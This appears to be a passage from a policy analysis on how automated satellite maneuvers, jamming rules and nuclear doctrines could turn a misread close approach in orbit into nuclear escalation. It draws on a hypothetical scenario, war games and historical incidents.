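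A human commander would have to plan for several satellites to move within hours of each other, but automation could cause this by accident. If one country's inspector or bodyguard satellites all used the same software, a single trigger, such as a faulty tracking update, could move several of them at nearly the same time. To a foreign analyst, this would look like coordination. No such event is publicly known.

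An ordinary breakdown, like the component failure that disabled the last Defense Support Program satellite in 2008, could also look like an attack if a Russian inspector satellite was nearby. Raju and Wan report that operators used to attribute most failures to natural causes such as radiation, but experts now think operators might suspect an attack even in peacetime. Computer intrusions can also be misread, because code that only collects intelligence can look like code meant to disable a system.

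### Losing the means to dismiss a false alarm

Warning systems sometimes give false alarms, and the best-known one came from satellites. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new Oko system reported one US missile launch, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles. Raju and Wan write that Petrov waited for corroborating evidence, which never came, and reported that the alert was false. Reflected sunlight had registered on the satellites as missile exhaust.

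The incident is good evidence that a warning system can fail in ways its designers did not expect, and that a second kind of sensor is valuable. It is weaker evidence that the world came within minutes of nuclear war. Petrov did not control any missiles, and more senior officers could have asked what the radars showed. But the incident came less than four weeks after Soviet pilots had shot down a South Korean airliner, when relations with Washington were among the worst of the Cold War.

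The same arithmetic that makes most alerts about close approaches false shows how much a second sensor matters. Suppose that satellites and radar each detect 99 percent of real attacks, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm in the period considered. Assume too that their errors are independent. The probability that an attack is real is then:

| Reports | Attack seemed a 1 in 10,000 chance | Attack seemed a 1 in 100 chance |
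|---|---|---|
| One system raises an alarm, the other sees nothing | 0.1% | 9% |
| One system raises an alarm, the other is out of action | 9% | 91% |
| Both systems raise an alarm | 99% | 99.99% |

The rates are again illustrative. In the quiet case, a working second system lets officers dismiss a false alarm almost completely. If an enemy has just knocked out the satellites, officers lose that check and also have reason to think an attack is more likely. The same false radar alarm could then imply a 91 percent chance of attack, compared with 0.1 percent in the quiet case.

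The second system also has to be able to detect the attack. During the first ten minutes, a radar that detects nothing does not show that a satellite alarm is false, because a real missile would still be below the radar's horizon. Officers therefore have to wait for the most useful evidence while the time left to decide shrinks.

The American rule that two kinds of source must agree, if followed strictly, would prevent a radar error alone from causing a launch after the US lost its satellites. But a real attack could then destroy the missiles in their silos before the US responded, and commanders who feared this might want to relax the rule. The US is better able to wait than most countries because its submarines at sea would survive. This gives American leaders a strong reason not to launch on a single warning, but they might not see it that way with ten minutes to decide.

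Artificial intelligence could help by processing sensor data faster and more accurately. If it saved two minutes of analysis, leaders could use that time to wait for radar data, but Raju and Wan worry that it would also increase the pressure to act quickly.

China may soon face this problem for the first time. General Gebara of the US Air Force told Congress in April that China is moving toward launching its missiles on warning of an attack (Gebara 2026). Under that policy, a false alarm could be catastrophic, whereas a country that plans to absorb an attack before retaliating can treat one as an embarrassment. Losing a warning satellite would also be more frightening. Acton thought in 2019 that China would more probably adopt such a policy during a crisis than keep it in place every day. That would reduce the number of dangerous days, but they would come when tensions are already high.

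### What nuclear policies threaten

The US and Russia both suggest that they might use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on warning and communications satellites, and both leave the details vague.

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of nuclear policy, has the clearest American wording. It said the US might consider using nuclear weapons after significant non-nuclear strategic attacks, and its examples included attacks on "warning and attack assessment capabilities". The 2022 review dropped the examples. It said nuclear weapons also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks", but did not explain what those were.

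The 2022 review is the latest formal one. The administration decided not to write another, and Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, praised the declaratory policy of President Trump's first term, according to Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reported that Colby and the head of US Strategic Command confirmed in August 2026 that declaratory policy would not change. Foreign governments could reasonably conclude that the 2018 examples still reflect American thinking. The position may still change. In late November, two senators demanded that the Pentagon drop new plans involving tactical nuclear weapons, according to *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026).

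Russia's current nuclear deterrence policy, which replaced the 2020 version on 19 November 2024, lists conditions that make nuclear use possible (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence*, 2024). One is an attack on critical state or military infrastructure, "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". This condition doesn't mention satellites, but warning and communications satellites would fit the description. Another condition is "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies, and Russia needs reliable sensors to get such data.

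In 2020 Russia listed missile defenses and strike systems in space among the dangers that its nuclear forces should counter. The 2024 list adds "anti-satellite warfare assets". The list covers military risks in general, and the conditions for nuclear use are separate, so the addition does not mean that Russia would answer an anti-satellite weapon with a nuclear one.

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, which formally rules out a nuclear response to an attack on a satellite. Chinese analysts mostly trust this promise, but foreign officials are more doubtful. China could still disperse its mobile missiles after such an attack without breaking the promise, and the US might mistake that for preparation to use them.

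Vague threats may deter attacks on a wider range of satellites than a precise list would. Russia's stated policy makes uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use a principle of deterrence. But commanders can't reliably avoid a red line unless they know roughly where it is. Acton also considers the 2018 American threat disproportionate and thinks an opponent might dismiss it as bluster. Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall has suggested that governments agree to treat certain satellites as off limits.

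### A nuclear weapon in orbit

US officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that could carry a nuclear warhead. Russia denied it, and later vetoed a UN resolution reaffirming the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. In October 2026, the US Defense Intelligence Agency published an assessment that Russia is developing such a weapon. Using it could damage thousands of satellites belonging to countries and companies around the world, according to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026).

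On 23 November 2026, three German news organizations reported that Western intelligence agencies expect Russia to launch the weapon soon. Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026) summarized their findings. The satellite, Sputnik-S, has reportedly been in storage near Moscow for several years, and in early November the agencies warned that Russia could launch it within 60 days. The Russian embassy in Berlin called the accusations unfounded and "part of a propaganda campaign", and the Kremlin's spokesman said they were hardly worth taking seriously. Germany's space command and foreign intelligence agency would neither confirm nor deny the reports, according to Cook's *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (2026).

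The claim that Russia is working on such a weapon is fairly well supported. American intelligence has stood by it publicly since 2024, and Cosmos 2553, which Russia launched in February 2022, is a plausible test satellite. Russia says the satellite tests equipment under radiation. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) describes Sputnik-S as probably an operational version of Cosmos 2553. The claim of an imminent launch is weaker because it rests on unnamed officials and outsiders cannot check it.

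Space has no air to carry a blast wave, so a nuclear explosion there damages satellites mainly through radiation. X-rays hit satellites in direct view of the explosion. Electrons from the explosion become trapped in the Earth's magnetic field, and satellites that repeatedly pass through them can fail over the following days and months. An American test in 1962, Starfish Prime, disabled several satellites this way, including Britain's first. Experts cited in the German reports estimate that an explosion would disable about a third of the satellites in low Earth orbit within hours or days.

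Existing warning satellites would be damaged much less, because most are in GEO. A satellite 35,000 km from an explosion receives nearly 5,000 times less X-ray energy than one 500 km away. The weapon would affect nuclear risk mainly through its presence in orbit and how each side expected the other to react to it.

Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that Russia would be "very likely" to use such a weapon in a conflict, because its opponent would otherwise destroy the weapon first. His concern is reasonable, but it depends on the opponent being able to destroy it. According to the German reports, US intelligence thinks there would be virtually no effective way to counter the satellite once it is in orbit. If so, Russia would have less reason to use it quickly. A German military representative has proposed developing weapons that could disable such satellites. These might give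 the West some protection but also create the pressure Dean describes.

Russia would also have reasons not to use the weapon. An explosion would damage Russian and Chinese satellites along with American ones, and could endanger Chinese astronauts. But Western forces depend more on satellites than Russian forces do, so Russia might still think an explosion would be to its advantage, particularly if it were losing a war.

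Russian military thinking makes attacks on satellites harder to interpret as purely conventional. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) reports that Moscow has long planned to destroy American satellites in the opening salvo of a nuclear war, and that Soviet weapons were aimed at the small number of US warning satellites. An American officer who knows this and sees a warning satellite fail during a crisis has some reason to fear that missiles will follow. But Russia might also attack satellites in a conventional war without escalating to nuclear weapons, and the first attack could look the same in both cases.

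### Would more satellites solve the problem?

All three routes are more dangerous if a country depends on a few satellites. The US has responded by buying more satellites and spreading them across different orbits, so that an enemy gains less from attacking any one. If losing a satellite makes little difference, the country doesn't have to treat the loss as the start of a nuclear war.

The argument is largely right about single losses, because even the existing American satellites overlap in coverage. A satellite in GEO can see a missile field at 55 degrees north if their longitudes differ by less than about 75 degrees. With six satellites spaced evenly around GEO, every such field would be in view of two or three, so losing one would leave at least one watching. The US would lose some accuracy, because two views of the same exhaust plume fix its position better than one.

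Large constellations in LEO would reduce the risk further. A satellite at 1,000 km can view about 7 percent of the Earth's surface, so an average point would be in view of about seven satellites in a constellation of 100. A close approach to one of them would threaten almost none of the warning coverage. Early-warning satellites in LEO are a new development. Raju and Wan wrote in 2024 that none of the three countries had any.

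A nuclear explosion would do the most damage in low orbits, however, where one weapon could disable many satellites that would be tedious to attack individually. Small satellites that track hypersonic missiles would also be very useful in a conventional war, which would give an enemy more reason to attack many of them. Having more satellites makes accidents and isolated attacks less alarming, but it helps less in a large war, when an enemy would attack as many as it could.

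Ground radars can back up warning satellites, but they detect an attack later. American radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain also support missile defense as well as warning of nuclear attack, so an enemy might attack both satellites and radars to gain an advantage in a conventional war. In a 2017 Carnegie Endowment study of entanglement, conducted with Russian and Chinese teams, Russian experts thought that the radio channels controlling warning satellites were more vulnerable than the command systems of nuclear forces, and that interference with these channels could create a false warning.

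Nuclear orders can also travel without satellites, for example by landline or by radio from aircraft. In 2019, Acton considered airborne command posts the least vulnerable American link, though future long-range interceptors might threaten them. The US also plans to carry nuclear orders on a new satellite system separate from the one that serves ordinary forces. This would make an attack's purpose clearer, because an enemy fighting a conventional war would have little reason to attack the nuclear satellites. But it would also make it easier for an enemy planning a first strike to identify which satellites to hit.

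Most of this reassurance applies to the US. Russia has launched only six of its current warning satellites, and China's system is new and largely secret. Both countries worry more than the US does about losing their nuclear forces in a first strike. Acton and colleagues found in 2018 that officials and experts in Russia and China generally did not see inadvertent escalation as a serious risk, which could make them quicker to assume that a strange event was deliberate. If a software error caused an American satellite to drift toward a Russian or Chinese warning satellite, it could therefore be more dangerous than if the roles were reversed.

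## How could a misread automated maneuver escalate, step by step?

No publicly known automatic maneuver in orbit has set off a military crisis, so the case below is hypothetical. Two nuclear-armed countries, Blue and Red, are in a regional standoff, and neither has fired. Blue has an early-warning satellite in GEO and a bodyguard satellite 30 km to its west. One of Red's communications satellites, farther east, starts to malfunction, and Red sends an inspector satellite from the west to look at it. The route passes 20 km below Blue's early-warning satellite.

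In 2018, China's SJ-17 flew to another Chinese satellite that had probably malfunctioned, according to *Mitigating Noncooperative RPOs in Geosynchronous Orbit* by Weeden and two co-authors.

| Step | What Blue may infer | What Red may infer | Time available | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector drifts closer | Red may be preparing to blind Blue's warning system | Nothing, since this is a routine errand | Over 5 days from 1,000 km away | Red announces the route and purpose |
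| The warning satellite dodges | The satellite has protected itself | Blue is matching the inspector's orbit | 19 hours until the expected pass | Blue explains the burn, or leaves the decision to people |
| The bodyguard heads for the inspector | The guard is doing its job | Blue is attacking | 6 hours, minus any delay in tracking | The guard waits for human approval |
| The inspector jams the guard | Red has begun to attack Blue's warning system | The inspector has defended itself | Perhaps minutes, if Blue fears a missile attack | Officers check radars and other satellites |

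### From the drift to the jamming

**The drift.** A satellite orbiting 20 km below GEO gains about 188 km (3π × 20 km) a day on the satellites in GEO. Blue's controllers can watch the inspector approach for days, but they don't know about the malfunction, which Red has reason to hide during a crisis. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell told SpaceNews that a satellite that stops beside another may be spying, or may have taken the only free parking space. The crisis would make the innocent explanation harder for Blue's controllers to believe.

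Blue has programmed the warning satellite to dodge automatically if a foreign satellite is due to pass within 30 km in the next day. This rule is normally unnecessary because a satellite in GEO can stay in constant contact with the ground, but in this scenario Blue feared jamming and switched it on. The satellite fires its thrusters when the inspector is 150 km away.

Any burn changes the warning satellite's orbit, so it can't just move aside. To stay ahead of the inspector, it brakes by 0.73 m/s. This lowers its average altitude by 20 km, so it drifts east as fast as the inspector does. The gap then varies between about 110 and 190 km each day.

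The dodge is effective, but it looks threatening to Red. Blue's warning satellite has left its assigned position, dropped to the inspector's average altitude and matched the inspector's drift, much as Cosmos 2612 matched orbits with ICEYE-X36 before approaching it. Climbing would have looked no better, because the warning satellite would have drifted back toward the inspector and doubled the closing speed. A north-south burn of the same size would have been easier to recognize as a dodge, but it would have moved the satellite at most 10 km to the side and returned it to its original plane every 12 hours.

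A similar encounter in February 2022 did not lead to a crisis. The American inspection satellite USA 270 approached two Chinese satellites, Shiyan-12-01 and Shiyan-12-02, which left in opposite directions. An analyst at the tracking company COMSPOC described the pair as "getting out of Dodge", but the maneuver also put one of them between the sun and USA 270, an ideal position for photographing it.

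Minutes after the dodge, the software on Blue's bodyguard satellite sends it toward the inspector. A burn of about 4 m/s will get it there in six hours, at a closing speed of about 5 m/s. Blue has programmed the bodyguard to stop 5 km short and take pictures, but Red doesn't know this.

Red may not have the full six hours to respond. Ordinary ground telescopes cannot see satellites in daylight, which leaves an average gap of 12 hours a day, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*. Infrared telescopes and sensors in orbit can fill part of the gap. If they don't, Red's analysts could learn of both burns at once, when the guard is already close. A ground telescope also might not show whether the guard had stopped, because two satellites several kilometers apart in GEO can blur into one point.

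Red also has reason to think the guard is armed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward ‘Bodyguard’ Satellites* describes bodyguard satellites that could shield another satellite and counterattack. It mentions a European project, which France joined in 2024, to build an "Autonomous Space Situational Awareness Bodyguard" for about $6.5 million.

Red has programmed its inspector to jam any foreign satellite that comes within 20 km. The guard comes within that range about an hour before it is due to arrive, and the inspector starts jamming it. The warning satellite, about 110 km away, happens to receive commands on a nearby frequency. The jamming is about 30 times weaker there than at the guard, but it could still be about 100,000 times stronger than the signal from an equally powerful transmitter on the ground, before allowing for where the antennas point.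 Blue's controllers can no longer command their warning satellite.

This is the least certain step, because it requires an armed inspector, an automatic jamming rule and an unlucky choice of frequencies. Blue would also have evidence that no attack was under way. Jamming a satellite's receiver does not block the data it sends to the ground, so Blue would still receive its missile-warning data, which would show no launches. But leaders might hear only that Red is jamming a warning satellite. They may then raise the readiness of their nuclear forces, which Red would see.

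### When does responding pay?

Blue did not have to be reckless to program its satellites this way. Suppose an approach has a probability p of being an attack. Responding to a harmless approach costs C, in fuel, lost observations and diplomatic trouble. Responding to a real attack avoids a loss of L. On average, responding costs (1 − p)C and waiting costs pL, so responding pays when

p > C/(C + L)

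| Loss avoided (L) | Probability of attack above which responding pays |
|---|---|
| Equal to C | 50% |
| 9 times C | 10% |
| 20 times C | 4.8% |
| 99 times C | 1% |

An alert like the one in the earlier base-rate example has a 9 percent chance of being right. If L is 20 times C, the expected loss is 0.91C from responding and 1.8C from waiting, so Blue should respond even though the approach is probably harmless. If L is only nine times C, Blue should wait.

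A country has reason to respond to even weak evidence of a threat to a valuable satellite. Losing a weather satellite would be expensive, but losing a warning satellite could leave the country less able to detect a nuclear attack. Operators protecting the most sensitive satellites therefore have the strongest reason to react to false alarms, which also do the most harm around those satellites.

The rule applies when the response always works. If it works only half the time, the threshold for L = 20C rises from 4.8 to 9.1 percent, and the 9 percent alert no longer justifies a response. A guard that succeeds more often lowers the threshold again. Eddy, Al-Husseini and Kochenderfer (2026), in *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games*, simulated a guard defending a satellite in low orbit. The attacker started 1 km from the satellite and the guard 200 m from it. To win, the guard had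 to get within 10 m of the attacker or keep it more than 50 m from the satellite for 30 minutes. Against attackers able to reach the satellite, a better planning method raised the guard's chance of success by at least 10 percentage points in 56 to 74 of 90 setups.

In simple chases, by contrast, the result depended mostly on who had more propellant. Militaries thus have a good reason to give guards sophisticated software. But the simulated guard is set up to treat its opponent as an attacker, so the results don't show how it would behave near a satellite that might be harmless. *A Fast Convergent Algorithm for Solving Non-convex Partially-Decoupled Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2026) lets the protected satellite flee while the guard blocks the attacker. This is closer to Blue's case, but the attacker is still hostile by design.

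A more serious problem is that C is easy to underestimate. It should include the chance that the other side misreads the response. Suppose fuel and lost observations cost 1 unit, the protected satellite is worth 20, and responding to a harmless approach has a 5 percent chance of starting a conflict that costs 200. The true value of C is then 1 + 0.05 × 200 = 11, and the threshold rises from 4.8 percent to

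11/(11 + 20) ≈ 35%

With these numbers, Blue should not send its guard on a 9 percent alert. But nobody knows the real chance of starting a conflict. *Resilience as a Response to Russian Threats in Space*, from the Berlin research institute SWP, warns that even temporary interference with a third country's satellites would be an escalation with consequences that are hard to calculate. An engineer who leaves those consequences out of the software for that reason is in effect setting them to zero.

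Cheap responses, such as closing a shutter, can still have low thresholds. Approaching or jamming a foreign satellite should require much stronger evidence.

### How defensive rules feed each other

Each response also changes what the other side believes. Suppose Red thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Blue is about to attack its inspector. Red then sees the guard approaching, which it considers 20 times more likely if Blue is attacking than if it isn't. The odds of an attack rise from 1 to 99 to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 percent. If Red's threshold for jamming is 10 percent, the inspector jams.

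Blue initially estimated a 9 percent chance that it was facing an attacker rather than a harmless inspector. If its analysts consider jamming 30 times more likely from an attacker, their estimate rises to about 75 percent. Both governments initially thought an attack unlikely, but each has now given the other strong reasons for alarm without doing anything it regards as aggressive.

But Blue's analysts have made a mistake. They treated the jamming as new evidence of Red's original plans, when it was a reaction to Blue's own guard. If a harmless inspector with a defensive rule would jam an approaching guard as readily as a hostile inspector would, the jamming is not evidence either way, and Blue's estimate should stay at 9 percent. To correct this, Blue must know, or at least suspect, that Red has such a rule. Militaries have reasons to keep these rules secret, which makes the error more likely.

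Versions of Blue's rule appear in published American proposals. In the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Securing Our Military Satellites Against Shadowing Spacecraft*, policy analyst Brian Chow called for protective zones and bodyguard spacecraft around early-warning and nuclear communications satellites. *Why the Next Pearl Harbor Could Go Down in Space*, published in The National Interest, would have the bodyguards "block or grapple with" any spacecraft that entered a zone. This would make Red's fears reasonable, because an inspector's controllers could not tell whether an approaching bodyguard was coming to photograph the inspector or to grab it.

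*The Trump Self-Defense Doctrine for the New Space Era* describes a defender whose satellites have foreign spacecraft right beside them. The defender can destroy the spacecraft first and look like the aggressor, or wait and lose the satellites. A limit proposed in The Space Review would address this problem by letting a country strike first only if more than an announced number of spacecraft, such as two, three or four, were stalking its satellites. Red's single inspector would not exceed that limit. The safeguard is sensible because several simultaneous approaches are better evidence of an attack than one. But it applies only to striking first, and Blue's guard could cause alarm without firing.

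Weeden and his co-authors are more skeptical. They warn that guardian satellites could increase tensions, particularly if their owner deploys them in secret.

### What autonomy adds, and what it may remove

Human controllers could make every one of these moves. They could also misread them, so autonomy does not create the danger.

Automation does remove chances to stop the escalation. Four things had to happen after the drift: the dodge, the guard's approach, the jamming and a nuclear alert. Suppose people would let each one happen only one time in five. A drift would then lead to the full sequence in one of every 625 (5⁴) cases. If software carried out the first three steps automatically, only the decision about the alert would remain, and the full sequence would follow in one of every five cases. These figures are invented. They assume that people decide independently at each step, which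 a panicked command center may not do, and that the software's rules always trigger the next step. A rule that kept the guard in place would stop the sequence every time.

Speed matters for the same reason. The warning satellite had 19 hours before the inspector passed, plenty of time for a meeting or a telephone call, but the software used none of it. The guard then left within minutes, before anyone in Red could have asked about the dodge. If Blue's other guards ran the same software and shared alerts, several could move at the same time and appear to be making a coordinated attack.

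Automatic moves are also hard to read as signals. A general who sends a guard satellite halfway and stops it there is probably sending a message, but software may make the same move only because that route uses the least fuel. Governments could reduce this problem by publishing the rules their software follows, which might make its moves easier to interpret than a general's. But an opponent could also learn from those rules exactly how to trigger a move.

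Finally, observers may not know whether a person ordered the maneuver. In *China Can Track GSSAP*, Burke (2024) could not determine whether the Shiyan-12 satellites had detected the American inspector autonomously in 2022 or Chinese operators had correctly anticipated it. In a crisis, Red would want to know whether Blue's leaders had sent the guard. If Blue blamed its software, that might be true, but it would also be a convenient excuse. *Parameters to Assess Escalation Risks in Space* (Raju, 2025) argues that unpredictability leaves less room to clear up such misperceptions.

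Autonomy can also reduce the risk of escalation. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, so it applies the same threshold on the tenth day of a crisis as on the first, unless somebody changes the settings. If a satellite can dodge without orders, its owner has less reason to fear that jamming would leave it helpless, and so less reason to attack the jammer first. Because nobody is aboard, a government can also accept losing a guard satellite, so it can program one never to use force first.

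These are real advantages, but they depend on what the government programs. Pressure to fire first can come from panic, but also from the belief that waiting would be disastrous, which enters the decision rule as a large L. Software with a 5 percent threshold would fire in cases where a frightened officer might have.

In agreed close approaches, commercial spacecraft already often fly most of the way by themselves but stop at one or more hold points until a person tells them to continue. A hold point 50 km from the inspector would have let Blue's guard start quickly while its controllers found out what Red was doing.

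### Don't orbital approaches take days?

Satellites on long journeys mostly move too slowly for a misread maneuver to escalate out of control. In October 2017, Russia's Luch satellite drifted about 0.9 degrees a day toward Athena-Fidus, a French-Italian military communications satellite, and took less than a week to arrive. The trip required a velocity change of about 5 m/s. Chinese controllers did not need to make split-second decisions in August 2020, when they spotted an approaching American satellite and moved their own away in little more than 24 hours, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China, Russia Test New Space War Tactics* (2021).

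An attacker can go faster by burning more fuel. The Carnegie Endowment study estimates that crossing 700 km in GEO takes about a day if the satellite saves fuel, but could take six hours, or even two to three. According to the equations of relative motion used for close approaches, reaching the target and stopping there requires a total velocity change of about 6 m/s over one day, 70 m/s over six hours and 200 m/s over two hours. An attacker that intended to ram would not need to stop, which would roughly halve these figures. Even two hours is enough time for a prepared team if it notices the first burn promptly.

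An attack could take only minutes if the other satellite is already close. Luch stayed near Athena-Fidus for over two months and at one point came within 12.5 km. From there, a burn of 10 m/s would have covered the distance in about 21 minutes. The slow approach would have ended weeks earlier, and the target's owner might have got used to Luch's presence by then. France publicly accused Russia of espionage over Luch, but it made no such complaint about a Pakistani communications satellite that had been in the same area for some time.

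Other attacks need no approach at all:

- **Jamming.** A radio signal from the ground reaches GEO in about an eighth of a second.
- **Lasers.** Light is just as fast, and a laser attack can be reversible and leave little evidence of who did it, as Aerospace Corporation notes in a catalog of threats to spacecraft. The objection keeps some force here, because the Carnegie study expects ground-based lasers to remain too weak to damage satellites in GEO for the foreseeable future. Temporarily dazzling a sensor takes less power, and a laser on a nearby satellite would also need less.
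- **Cyberattack.** One hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled ground terminals on the KA-SAT network, which uses a satellite in GEO. Hainaut (2026), in *European Autonomy in Orbit*, reports that it affected tens of thousands of broadband users across Europe. No spacecraft had to move.

A fast attack may coincide with a slow, innocent approach. If a cyberattack cut a warning satellite's link while an inspector satellite was drifting past, the warning satellite's owner would probably suspect the inspector first. Finding the real cause could take longer than the crisis allowed. Via Satellite's *To Achieve Space Dominance, the U.S. Must Eliminate Strategic Ambiguity* (2026) reports that when the communications satellite Intelsat 33E broke up in GEO in October 2024, investigators needed days of tracking and analysis to determine the full extent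 of the debris. They also confirmed that no adversary had been involved.

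## What do war games and past incidents show?

No crisis like the one in the worked case has happened, so militaries and research institutes rehearse imaginary ones in war games, where organizers describe a series of events and players decide how their government should respond. In September, Livingstone (2026) wrote in *US ‘not prepared’ to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says* that a war-gaming report had found the US has no tested response to a nuclear detonation in space. According to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Space Nuclear Weapons Analysis*, policymakers also lack clear guidance and plans for confirming such a threat, managing nuclear coercion and recovering from an explosion.

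The leaders of a government with no tested response would have to improvise, and they might do too little or far too much.

### Games about a nuclear explosion

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center ran a three-move war game about North Korea using nuclear weapons to knock out satellites in low Earth orbit. The National Interest's *Pyongyang Goes Nuclear* reports that the players first found the idea a bit far-fetched but took it seriously by the middle of the game, and that some suggested China might do the same.

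The players also had no proportionate way to strike back, though the US had been assumed to have one. The National Interest suspects that real commanders don't either. A nuclear explosion in orbit might kill nobody, so bombing North Korea in response would be a much more severe attack. A second nuclear explosion in orbit would mostly hurt the US and its allies, which own far more satellites.

In March 2026 U.S. Space Command held the first of four planned exercises with commercial partners. *USSPACECOM executes inaugural APOLLO INSIGHT commercial integration wargame series* (Burns, 2026) describes a worst-case scenario involving weapons of mass destruction in space. The weapon was Russia's alleged nuclear anti-satellite system, according to Defense One's *A Russian space nuke was focus of US wargame, Space Command says* (2026).

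*Why D.C. defense experts wrestled with a simulated space nuke* (2026) describes another game, which Axios observed. About a dozen people from defense, intelligence, arms control and lawmaking debated who had set off a nuclear weapon in space and how to avoid an exchange of intercontinental missiles. They played two scenarios, one in which American satellites had poor protection against radiation and one in which the US was better prepared, and Axios called the difference "stark". The host, Fuse, sells radiation testing, so this result suits its business. Better protection would plausibly help, but one group playing each version once can't show by how much.

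The Foreign Policy Research Institute hosted a one-day exercise on 11 September 2026 for subject experts, former officials and people from space companies, according to Secure World Foundation's *FPRI Tabletop Exercise on Nuclear Escalation Dynamics in Space* (2026). One player, the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda, found that many specialists there were unfamiliar with salvage fuzing, which makes a warhead explode when something attacks it. In *Salvage Fuzing and Orbital Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Panda argues that destroying a suspected Russian nuclear weapon in orbit is probably a bad idea. A salvage fuze is a very simple automated response, and a commander who shot at the weapon to prevent an explosion could cause one.

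### A game that began with a close approach

*Space Superiority Through the Spectrum of Conflict* (Galbreath, Reeves and Pumroy, 2026) is the most detailed public account of a war game, and its game also covered the earlier stages of a conflict. In January 2026 the Mitchell Institute, an American research institute that promotes air and space power, gathered more than 50 experts from the military, government, industry, allied forces and universities for two days. The scenario lasted 180 days. Each of four teams took the perspective of one American regional command and proposed responses to five sets of events. The table shows what two of the teams faced.

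| Day | Indo-Pacific team | European team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | China captures a dead European commercial satellite without permission and moves it to a disposal orbit | Same event |
| 45 | China's jamming and lasing of US satellites becomes constant | A cyberattack disables thousands of satellite modems as Russian troops deploy to Belarus |
| 60 | Debris from a Chinese anti-satellite test kills an American astronaut | Russian GPS jamming leads to a collision between two airliners, killing 438 people |
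| 90 | China invades Taiwan and makes ten co-orbital attacks, some on US missile-warning satellites | Russia invades Latvia and destroys one US reconnaissance satellite |
| 180 | An unidentified country detonates a nuclear weapon in LEO | Same event |

The opening event was ambiguous, as a real approach might be. The European satellite stopped working when two Chinese satellites came within 200 km of it, so China could have either disabled it or taken advantage of an ordinary breakdown.

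The players disagreed about whether some events had crossed a threshold of conflict. They found the term "act of war" of little use and tried instead to decide which hostile acts needed a response. They often said their main obstacle was a lack of information, including about whether the attacker had intended the result. They also saw a drawback to announcing clear red lines, because an opponent could do a lot of damage while staying just below them.

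Once the players saw events in different regions as connected, they judged the events more hostile and favored more aggressive responses than they would have for any one event alone. Several automated satellites running the same software could create a false impression of such a connection if they all moved at once.

However, the game has serious limits as a study of escalation. The organizers had scripted the worsening events four months earlier, so they happened whatever the players proposed. All four teams were on the American side, so no opposing team could misread an American response. And the attacks on warning satellites came during an invasion, when it was already clear that a war had started.

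The Mitchell Institute varied the mission attacked, the weapon, the scale and place of the attack, the attacker, and what was happening elsewhere. It did not list automated responses among them, and no published game appears to have included satellites that maneuver or jam on their own. A better test would have two opposing teams play the same close approach many times, with automated satellites in half of the runs. Organizers could then compare how often teams escalated with and without them.

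### What surveys add

Surveys can reach more people than war games, though their questions are simpler. New Space Economy, a space news site, describes a University of North Dakota survey of 173 people, in which 53 percent said that destroying enough GPS satellites to disable the system would "definitely" be an act of war. If an adversary destroyed an American intelligence satellite, 59 percent would support destroying at least one foreign satellite in return, while fewer supported striking first.

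With so few respondents, the margin of error is at least 7 percentage points, so the first figure could be slightly more or less than half. Respondents were also asked about satellites that an enemy had clearly destroyed, which is a very different question from what to do about a foreign satellite that has come too close for unknown reasons.

In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin used an experiment to study support for retaliation after cyber and kinetic attacks. They varied the kind of attack, the damage, how certain the attacker's identity was and how soon people learned it. They argue that covertness, meaning the certainty and timing of attribution, affects escalation more than the attack's method or damage. The experiment did not involve satellites, so it is only indirect evidence of how people would react to incidents in space. Close approaches also raise a different problem,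 because observers often know who owns the satellite but not what its owner intends.

### Why neither games nor history give probabilities

If n similar cases pass without escalation, the chance of escalation in each case, p, is probably below the value that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If p were any higher, the chance of seeing no escalation at all would be less than 5 percent.

| Cases without escalation (n) | Highest plausible chance of escalation per case |
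|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single war game that ends calmly is almost no evidence of how likely escalation is. One that ends violently isn't much more informative, since the organizers may have chosen an unusually dangerous scenario. Even a thousand runs would only show how often those players escalate in that scenario when they know nobody will really die.

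A single game can still show that a particular path is possible, or that experienced people disagree about where a threshold lies. The Mitchell game showed such disagreement convincingly. Specialists with two days to talk could not agree on whether an event had started a conflict, so officials in two rival governments might not agree either.

### The record so far

No close approach in orbit is publicly known to have led to armed conflict. Raju notes that no country has used a kinetic weapon against another country's satellite. Secure World Foundation, whose latest survey covers events up to 28 February 2026, finds that only non-destructive counterspace capabilities are being used in active wars.

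The war in Ukraine provides evidence of restraint, because Russia has had both the means and a motive to destroy satellites. Ukraine's forces use foreign satellites to coordinate their troops and find Russian targets. Russia has threatened such satellites at the United Nations, and it showed in 2021 that it could destroy one. Raju describes the war as the first in which both sides could attack space systems. More than four years after the full-scale invasion, Russia is not known to have destroyed a satellite belonging to Ukraine or its supporters.

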